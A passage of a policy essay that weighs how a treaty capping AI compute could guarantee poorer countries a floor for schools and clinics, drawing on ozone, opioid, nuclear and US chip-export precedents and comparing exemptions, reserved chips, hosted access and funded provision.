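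At that pace the poorer group would reach half the rich-country level in about fifteen years. But in October 2025 Chloe Carpentier, a UNODC official, said that countries with low availability would need 230 years to reach half the rate of those with high availability, according to CND Blog's *CND Thematic Discussions on the Implementation of All International Drug Policy Commitments* (2025). Both figures can be right if most of the growth took place in middle-income countries and very little in the least-supplied ones.

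*INCB recommends increased morphine production for palliative care* (2025), from IDPC, a network of drug policy organisations, reports that the world used 33,547 kilograms of morphine directly for palliative care. Low- and middle-income countries, with more than four-fifths of the world's people, used 4,750 kilograms of that. INCB estimates that bringing every region to a minimally adequate level would take at least 43,000 kilograms a year, which is about a fifth of the 211,202 kilograms that manufacturers turned into codeine, a weaker opioid.

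Shortages are mostly not the cause of the disparity. The global supply is sufficient for the requirements that governments report, according to an INCB press release carried by UN Ukraine, but in many countries the reported figures are too low. *The Narcotics Menace*, Magzter's summary of INCB's report for 2023, attributes part of the disparity to governments that fail to estimate their medical needs accurately. A ministry without better data usually starts from what its hospitals used last year. If they used little because they had little, the next estimate is low too, because it measures need by what poor people already consume.

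Even so, a low estimate probably blocks few shipments, because a government can have it raised. Governments surveyed for a 2016 *Lancet* study by Berterame and colleagues reported that doctors lacked training, that doctors and patients feared addiction, and that money was short (cited in a fact sheet on opioid access by the International Association for the Study of Pain, IASP 2025). They also mentioned burdensome regulation and trade controls. INCB has since called on manufacturing countries to produce more pain medicines, partly to make them more affordable, according to the UN Information Service. That would help with the price, but hospitals won't order morphine if their doctors are afraid to prescribe it.

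Uganda did better than most of its neighbours by changing those conditions. It let specially trained nurses prescribe morphine from 2004, and a hospice mixed a cheap oral solution from imported powder, which the government provided free. The estimates system allowed this but did not cause it.

The system was no better at limiting excess. The United States consumes 27,709 standard daily doses of opioids per million people per day, according to IDPC, while INCB treats 200 as minimally adequate. For years, American doctors prescribed far more opioids than patients needed, and many people became addicted. Each government estimates its own medical need, so the US estimates rose with the prescriptions.

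### Peaceful nuclear technology

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, a programme to share civilian nuclear technology with countries that accepted controls on its use. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons agreed never to acquire them. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge, with regard for the needs of developing areas.

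The article sets no quantity and makes no particular country responsible. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, but suppliers decide whether to sell and on what terms. Poorer countries have mostly received training, advice and small equipment through the IAEA's technical cooperation programme. Some of this help has been valuable. In the 1990s, for example, the agency helped Zanzibar eliminate the tsetse fly, which spreads a deadly cattle disease, by releasing males sterilized by radiation.

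The International Atomic Energy Agency's technical cooperation programme is small and depends on voluntary contributions. Its yearly funding target is roughly €90 million for about 150 countries, an average of €600,000 each, which is enough to buy a little over twenty H100 chips. In 2022 more than 20 African countries still had no radiotherapy machine for cancer patients. The continent's only working nuclear power station is in South Africa.

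Poorer members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have repeatedly complained that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates export rules outside the treaty, denies them technology that Article IV entitles them to. Members also object that in 2008 the group lifted its restrictions for India, which had never joined the treaty and had tested nuclear weapons. Countries that had complied with the treaty could reasonably question what they had gained from it.

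Pakistan's complaint is that access can end at any moment. *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (Tahir, 2026), an opinion article in a Pakistani newspaper, recalls decades of American sanctions and says that expertise was "leased, with the lessor retaining the right of eviction". The complaint is less persuasive against the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, since Pakistan never signed it and was building a bomb, but it fairly describes any arrangement in which one supplier can switch off a service that hospitals or universities depend on.

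Nuclear suppliers had reason to be cautious. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and it described the explosion as peaceful too. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, developed a weapons programme and withdrew in 2003. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for a power station can also enrich it further for a bomb, so it is hard to grant a right to the peaceful use without giving access to the dangerous one. Compute poses a similar problem, because the same chips can run an AI tutor or train a new model.

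Supercomputers raised the same problem in the 1980s. India wanted one to forecast the monsoon, and by 1987 the Reagan administration had been debating the sale for years, according to The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders*. The Pentagon objected because of India's weapons programme and its ties with the Soviet Union. The Commerce Department eventually licensed a mid-powered machine. India then built its own supercomputer, so the restriction delayed the forecasts but did not keep the technology out of the country for long.

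### Chips

The United States came closest to a global limit on AI chips in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses sensitive exports, issued the AI Diffusion Rule (formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*). The rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen allies could buy freely. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), most other countries could each buy up to the equivalent of 50,000 advanced chips, or 100,000 if their governments signed a security arrangement with Washington. Companies that met strict security standards could apply for their own allowances.

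BIS measured the quotas in total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. The law firm Perkins Coie gives the country quota as 790 million TPP. BIS would normally approve licences until a country reached its quota and refuse them afterwards, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

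Small orders needed no licence and did not count against the quota. BIS's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) set the limit at 26.9 million TPP a year for each final buyer, or about 1,700 H100s. The White House had universities, medical institutions and research organisations in mind. Officials did not have to judge whether a buyer's use was essential, because the rule treated small orders as harmless.

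This would have been enough for the imaginary country of 50 million people. Its schools and clinics need about 4,700 H100-equivalents on the generous estimate, less than a tenth of the quota. The ministry could have bought them over three calendar years using only the small-order exemption.

However, the quota was the same regardless of a country's population. At the same rate per person, India would need about 136,000 H100-equivalents, nearly three times its quota, though it could have sought extra through government arrangements or approved companies. Iceland, with about 400,000 people, had the same quota as India. The Montreal Protocol avoided this problem by setting its ceiling per person.

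The rule also left out some of the people with the greatest need. The third group consisted of Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, which include China and Russia but also Afghanistan, the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Haiti, Somalia and South Sudan. BIS's default was to refuse licences for exports to this group, however small the order. A hospital there could therefore be refused chips because of a war or its government's conduct.

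Days before exporters were to start complying with these quotas on 15 May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status", according to Kharon, a research company that tracks sanctions and export controls.

The legal position then stayed unclear for eighteen months. On 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that BIS should have submitted its decision to Congress (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*). Meanwhile, Chinese companies may have bought advanced chips without the required licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, according to Quartz (2026). At the end of May BIS stated that companies with a Chinese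 parent had needed a licence all along, wherever they were.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule and its country quotas. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the small-order exemption is also gone. BIS now requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to about 45 countries, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). The latest additions are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on.

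Kenya and Nigeria are not on the list, so a ministry in either country can buy chips without a licence, which is simpler than the quotas. A public hospital in Brazil now needs a licence even for a single server. An American company that builds a data centre in Brazil does not need one if it meets reporting requirements, so the rule makes it easier for the hospital to rent from an American supplier than to own its chips.

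The rule also covers rented computing. A supplier needs a licence to send chips to any data centre in the world that it knows provides more than 12 million TPP to companies from embargoed countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100s. A clinic assistant for the whole Democratic Republic of Congo would fall well below the threshold, but a tutor for all its pupils might not.

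Even the clinic assistant isn't protected, because the threshold seems to add up everything the data centre provides to customers from all the listed countries. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the aim is mainly to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of computing abroad, but if a data centre has a large Chinese customer, a Congolese ministry's few chips count toward the same total. Companies also tend to obey export restrictions more strictly than they have to, as The Cairo Review points out, and they may find it easier to drop a small customer in Kinshasa than to document who owns it.

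The November rule contains an exemption by purpose for commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see on shopping sites and social media. BIS explains that these don't pose the same threat to national security. The Legal 500 lists no similar exemption for hospitals or schools. A rule based on Shue's distinction would have protected hospitals first, but this exemption is based only on danger. An assistant running an existing model is probably as harmless as a shopping site, so BIS could extend the exemption to it without accepting any argument about need.

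In January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began reviewing license applications to export certain advanced chips to China and Macau case by case instead of presuming refusal, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The change did not apply to the poorer countries on the embargo list.

### Which protections held

| Protection | Who judged need | Amount protected | Result |
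|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone: grace period | Nobody | Up to 0.3 kg per person a year | Poorer countries phased out CFCs later, with some smuggling |
| Ozone: essential uses | All parties, on experts' advice | Set for each use | Shrank to almost nothing |
| Opioids | Each government, with outside review | The government's own estimate | Under 6% of the rich-country level per person |
| Nuclear energy | In practice, suppliers | None stated | Modest aid, and some weapons |
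| AI Diffusion Rule | Nobody, for small orders | About 1,700 chips per buyer, 50,000 per country | Withdrawn before it applied |

The essential-use test for CFCs has the best record. It relied on experts independent of the applicant, stated quantities, and regular reviews. Luck also helped, because chemists kept finding substitutes, so reviewers could approve less each time. Essential uses of compute may grow instead. If clinics come to depend on AI assistants, an honest reviewer would have to approve more each year.

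Exemptions grew or leaked where nobody had fixed an amount. Quarantine fumigation has no ceiling, and neither does a country's right to peaceful nuclear energy. The opioid estimates are ceilings in name, but a government can raise its own. Even a fixed amount can be evaded. Under the BIS rule, thirty shell companies buying 1,700 chips each could together have acquired a whole country's quota in a year. BIS withdrew the rule before anyone could find out whether smugglers would do this. The draft by Scher and colleagues exempts only sixteen chips per owner, so reaching the same total would take over 3,000 shell companies, which would be harder to hide.

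When a right on paper delivered little, its holders usually lacked money or staff. At the H100 price that Scher and colleagues give, using a quota of 50,000 chips would cost about $1.6 billion, which few low-income governments could afford. Morphine is a harder case because it is cheap, legal and, by governments' own estimates, in sufficient supply, yet patients in many countries still die without it. A ministry could likewise have an undisputed right to chips and fail to use it if nobody trained the nurses or kept the servers running.

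The regimes also differ in who could refuse a request. Under the Montreal Protocol, an applicant took part in the meeting of all parties that decided its request, and could cite an expert report. Countries seeking nuclear technology had to persuade the few governments that could supply it. Scher and colleagues' draft is closer to the nuclear arrangement, since the United States and China could each veto an exemption for medical technology.

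## What form could a protected floor take, and would it hold poorer countries back?

A protected floor could be an exemption from the cap, a reserve of chips that nobody may sell, guaranteed access to models that a supplier hosts, or a service that somebody else funds. It matters who would have to act on a claim to compute, because a treaty that only recognised the claim could fail. Governments have recognised since 1961 that patients need morphine, for example, but in many countries patients still go without it.

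| Form | Who holds the right | Who must pay or supply | Where the chips stand | If the supplier withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption | Anyone whose use qualifies | Nobody, but inspectors must leave the user alone | Wherever the user has them | Chips on site run until they break, and a rented service ends |
| Reserved chips | A government, for its people | Chipmakers set the chips aside, and the buyer pays | In the country or a shared regional centre | Chips on site keep running, but replacements stop |
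| Hosted access | Clinics, schools or their ministry | The company that runs the model, and its government | Usually in the supplier's country | The service stops the same day |
| Funded provision | People below the minimum, through their government | Richer governments and companies | Wherever the money can best provide them | The service fades as bills, salaries and repairs go unpaid |

An exemption from the cap meets only the first of Shue's three duties, which is not to deprive people of what they have. Reserving chips for a poor country serves the second duty, to protect people from deprivation, because it shields the country from richer buyers. Hosted access and funded provision serve the third, to aid people who are deprived.

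### An exemption protects what a clinic already has

An exemption would have suited the rice-farming family, because the family already had a field and only needed a treaty that didn't restrict its use. An exemption would also suit a ministry with its own servers. It would keep inspectors from shutting down the ministry's AI assistant and would place almost no burden on other countries.

Many countries have too little computing power to benefit from an exemption. The UN Secretary-General's *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) sorts countries into five tiers of AI maturity. Those in the lowest tier, "AI nascent", have unreliable connections, unstable energy, little computing power and few experts, so permission to run a clinic assistant would not help them. At the price Scher and colleagues give, the imaginary country of 50 million people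 would have to spend about $150 million on chips for its schools and clinics, plus the cost of electricity and engineers.

A clinic that rents its computing has no chips of its own to protect, so an exemption for clinics in Kenya would have to cover the foreign data centre that serves them.

### Chips that nobody may sell

To apply Shue's idea of inalienable emissions to a cap on chip production, the council that sets the quota could reserve part of each year's output for poorer countries and bar richer buyers from bidding for it. The amount would be small. On the generous estimate, basic services for 3.8 billion people would take about 360,000 H100-equivalents. If chips last five years, replacing them would take 72,000 a year, or three to four days of Broadcom's shipments for Google in the third quarter of 2026.

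The ministry would still have to pay for its chips and resist renting them out. In Shue's scheme the right belongs to people, and a family has good reason to keep its own cooking fuel. But a pupil can't be given a five-thousandth of a chip, so governments would hold the reserve. A government short of foreign currency might rent it to a foreign company and leave the schools with nothing.

A strict ban on selling would waste chips, however. India's government subsidises time on privately owned AI chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). A senior official said in October 2026 that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now", according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The government is therefore likely to encourage the owners to sell time to customers abroad at commercial rates. In its latest round, which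 covers 10,000 new GPUs, it will also buy five years of time in advance and hand it out as startups, researchers and others apply. A treaty could let countries sell time on reserved chips abroad while the chips were idle, as long as schools and clinics at home came first.

### Renting someone else's model

Guaranteed access to a hosted model is the form that requires the least from a poor country. A health ministry needs phones and a connection but no servers, and running the model costs a few cents per patient. This form is also the easiest to withdraw. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 abruptly went offline after a US government directive about cybersecurity, according to the Hindustan Times' *Innovation exists everywhere, opportunity does not*. Access later returned, but a clinic that relied on either model would have lost its assistant for a reason unrelated to its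 work.

The supplier's government therefore has to make a promise as well as the company. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, note that in January 2025 ChatGPT was unavailable in seven UN member states, including Syria and Venezuela. They also point out that a broken promise can leave a country more vulnerable than before if it had planned around the benefits. The ministry that cut places at its medical school because it had an AI assistant would be in that position.

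A copy of an open-weight model on a server in the capital would be cheap insurance. A clinic assistant for the imaginary country might need only two or three GB200s, so the ministry could run it locally and rent the tutoring, which takes far more compute. Guterres similarly recommends minimal local capacity plus cloud services for countries in the two lowest tiers. The local copy would probably be a Chinese model, since Chinese companies make most of the best open ones. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) calls the choice between proprietary American systems and open Chinese ones difficult for the countries that depend on them, partly because of safety and the technical skill required.

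### Who pays

Dennis and colleagues list three things that richer countries could share: the resources for developing AI, such as chips and data; access to finished systems; and the proceeds, such as part of companies' profits or of the tax on them. Money is the most flexible because a ministry can spend it on whatever is missing, such as engineers or solar panels. However, a cap on frontier models would probably reduce the profits available to share.

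At the running cost SemiAnalysis gives for a GB200, basic services for 3.8 billion people would cost about $2.8 billion a year, or 73 cents per person, not counting phones, connections and staff. Governments have raised that much before. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002, or about $2.8 billion a year. But HIV drugs save lives, and the trials in Nairobi and Kano have not shown that a clinic assistant does. If donors paid for AI out of the same health budgets, patients would probably be worse off.

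Who should pay depends on why a country lacks compute. Under a production quota, the governments that set the quota are partly responsible for the shortage, so they should pay for its effects on clinics, much as Shue thought rich countries should cut their excess emissions at their own expense. A country that would have had no chips even without the quota still has a claim to aid, which should come from whoever can best afford it.

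Guterres proposes a Global Fund for AI that would start with $1 billion to $3 billion and help countries out of the lowest tier within two to four years. It would pay for skills, data and national plans as well as compute, and it would have an exit strategy, so it is not meant to run a tutoring service permanently. Even $3 billion would pay for only about a year of services for the 3.8 billion people.

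One of his ideas for filling the fund is for large technology platforms to donate between 0.01 and 0.05 percent of the value of relevant transactions. Raising $2.8 billion a year at the higher rate would take $5.6 trillion of transactions. His model is an airline ticket charge that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. That is roughly $130 million a year, about a twentieth of what the services would cost.

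He also suggests copying the bonds that fund vaccines. Donor governments sign legally binding pledges for ten to twenty years, the World Bank sells bonds against the pledges, and the money is available at once. Binding pledges are closer to a right than donations are, because a company can stop donating without breaking any rule, and a clinic that relied on the donations has nobody to complain to. Guterres thinks such bonds would suit data centres. They would suit the buildings and power lines better than the chips, which will be obsolete long before a twenty-year pledge ends.

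### What countries have now

India's subsidy is an example of funded provision in which the recipient's own government pays. According to the Indian government's Press Information Bureau, more than 38,000 GPUs are available to startups, researchers, students and public institutions at 65 rupees an hour. Companies' lowest bids have averaged about 115 rupees, so the state seems to cover somewhat less than half the price. The state doesn't pay for the chips themselves, according to The Indian Express' *India’s GPU capacity may triple to 100,000 by 2026-end*. The chips are in Indian data centres, so they would still be there if the subsidy ended, though users would face a higher price. Replacements would still depend on foreign suppliers, since GPUs are "primarily manufactured in one country", according to the government's Digital India site.

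India's pool is just over a quarter of what its schools and clinics would need at the imaginary country's rate, counting every GPU as one H100. Indians have used little of it so far. By August 2026 the government had approved 237 projects and 9.3 million GPU-hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The whole pool could supply that many GPU-hours in about ten days. Some of the projects serve the public. Of the 190 approved by March, 78 were with government entities, according to News On AIR's *Total of 190 projects have been approved under India AI Mission* (2026). The state of Gujarat has since opened its own shared pool to government departments, as IANS's *Gujarat rolls out state-wide GPU framework to support AI projects* (2026) reports.

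Nobody in India has a right to a minimum amount of compute, because users have to apply for it. Singh reports in *India's AI compute race* that Omprakash Subbarao, of the Indian Institute of Science's research arm, warns that first come, first served could favour institutions that are already good at writing proposals. A district health office is unlikely to have that skill, so it could lose out.

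Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, argues that India should spend less on chips and more on data in its many languages, because computing becomes cheaper every year without state help. The weak uptake gives him some support. But he assumes a free market. A production quota or a ban on research into efficiency could stop the price from falling, which would give governments a better reason to pay for chips.

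International programmes have delivered less. In September 2024 a UN advisory body recommended a global fund "to put a floor under the AI divide", and governments asked Guterres for ways to finance it. *Objective 5.9*, the United Nations' tracking page, marks the milestone as completed because he submitted his report. But he was still proposing the fund in July 2026, according to Enterprise DNA, a training company.

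That month delegations from 163 countries attended the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The co-chairs reported growing agreement that countries need "capacity, not access alone", according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The meeting set no amounts, and the next is in New York in May 2027. Consultations beforehand drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). A treaty that combined a cap with a floor would address both priorities.

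Eighty-eight countries, including the United States and China, adopted the declaration from the February 2026 AI Impact Summit in New Delhi (Bhavsar, 2026, *AI Impact Summit 2026*). On access to compute and other basic resources, the signatories only "took note" of a voluntary, non-binding charter (Business Today, 2026), so it doesn't require any government to supply chips.

China made "shared benefits" one of three principles in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, and promised poorer countries help with infrastructure and access to AI products. In July 2026 it launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 signatory countries (Mills, 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*). It is unclear how much compute members will get from it. Dennis and colleagues mention a 2024 American partnership with $100 million in pledges, enough to pay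 for the services for 3.8 billion people for about two weeks.

### When a floor becomes a ceiling

People in countries that came late to AI often distrust offers of mere access. In September 2026, leaders from government, business and philanthropy met in New York to discuss how such countries could avoid becoming "consumers rather than creators" of the technology, according to Gulf News' *AI investment boom leaves social impact behind*. The United Arab Emirates, a rich country that co-hosted the meeting, would like to supply some of the computing. Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026) write from Southeast Asia, in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, that capacity-building must be the foundation of AI governance because officials there cannot evaluate the foreign systems they are supposed to govern. Costa Rica's co-chair of a session in Geneva said rules that assume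 every country has computing power and expert regulators "would reproduce inequality" (transcript of the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*).

Their worry also applies to a floor under a cap, though they were not discussing one. Suppose a treaty guarantees the imaginary country its 4,700 H100-equivalents. The council that allocates the rest of the year's chips could decide that the country's needs were met and give those chips to countries that already have large data centres. Donors might pay only for approved health and school applications. After ten years the country could have good AI tutors but nobody able to build one, while companies in rich countries kept the most capable systems. Gardiner feared much the same for a guaranteed minimum of emissions.

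Contracts could have the same effect. Dennis and colleagues warn that a company or government might share AI only if the recipient agrees not to build a competing model or use another company's cloud. Some technology transfers under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, came with patent and licensing terms that made it hard for recipients to adapt the technology.

Defenders of a floor can answer that a minimum doesn't stop anyone from getting more. That is true only if the treaty doesn't count guaranteed chips against what a country may buy. A country with no money would stay at the minimum, but it would be no better off without a floor.

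The floor could also rise over time. Guterres wants countries to climb from tier to tier, and those in the top tier train large models. But a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would rule out most of the training that sets the top tier apart, and a council of the United States and China would have little reason to vote for giving other countries more chips. The treaty could instead define the floor as a share of the world's working chips, say 2 percent, so that it would rise without a vote whenever richer countries added chips.

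The strongest reply is that a halt at the frontier would restrict rich countries first. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13, according to figures given by Costa Rica's co-chair. The United States and China would therefore give up most of the projects that a halt would stop. However, they would keep the models they had already trained, and a newcomer could never train an equal. That lead would be modest if a halt came soon, because the best downloadable model is only about three months behind the best closed one.

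The gap in chips is much wider, since the best open models need dozens of chips to run. A parity rule would help with both gaps. If the treaty lets a hospital in Boston use a model, a hospital in Lagos should be able to use it on the same terms, with funding if it can't pay.

A parity rule would still leave a country unable to build a frontier industry, but latecomers mostly ask for other things. The South Centre's *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026) calls for financing and measurable progress on promises governments have already made. Abhishek Singh, who runs India's AI programme, told The Indian Express that his pitch was "build AI in India, for India". Much of that work is adapting existing models. The technology chief of one Indian firm told Business Standard that training a large language model from scratch is impractical for many startups, so his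 company mostly uses its GPUs for fine-tuning and inference. Scher and colleagues' draft would allow this work, but a floor limited to finished applications would not. The floor should therefore include some chips for fine-tuning and money to train the engineers who do it.

### When every use becomes essential

A floor could also fail if governments had a reason to call all compute use essential. Essential uses would be hard to separate from the rest in India's compute pool, for example, because its users include ministries, universities and startups, and the same kind of fine-tuned model can answer questions about crop insurance or about a phone bill.

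If essential uses were exempt without limit, governments would be tempted to exaggerate what counts as essential, because every use with that label would escape the cap. A fixed amount per person would remove most of that temptation, because a country would get the same number of chips whatever it called its projects. Inspectors also wouldn't need to judge whether a startup's chatbot counts as a public service.

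Governments would then argue about the amount instead, and could get a larger one by choosing a service that uses more compute, such as an AI agent for each pupil in place of a text tutor. Having independent experts, like those who reviewed the essential uses of CFCs, set one standard for each service and revise it every few years would therefore be better than having each government estimate its own needs.

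Some excess would be tolerable. If governments persuaded the experts to approve twice as much compute as their schools and clinics needed, the floor would still take less than 4 percent of the world's chips. The extra chips would add little danger as long as they were in declared facilities, ran listed models and faced the same checks for hidden training as any others.

A fixed amount has a different weakness. Nobody outside the country checks whether the chips reach a clinic, so a government could use them all to watch its opponents. Guterres suggests that the fund tie some payments to agreed results and publish what the money achieved, as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria does. That would give outsiders some influence over how a government uses its chips, but latecomers would rightly see it as the kind of supervision they object to. If the payments stopped, patients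 would also suffer before government officials did.
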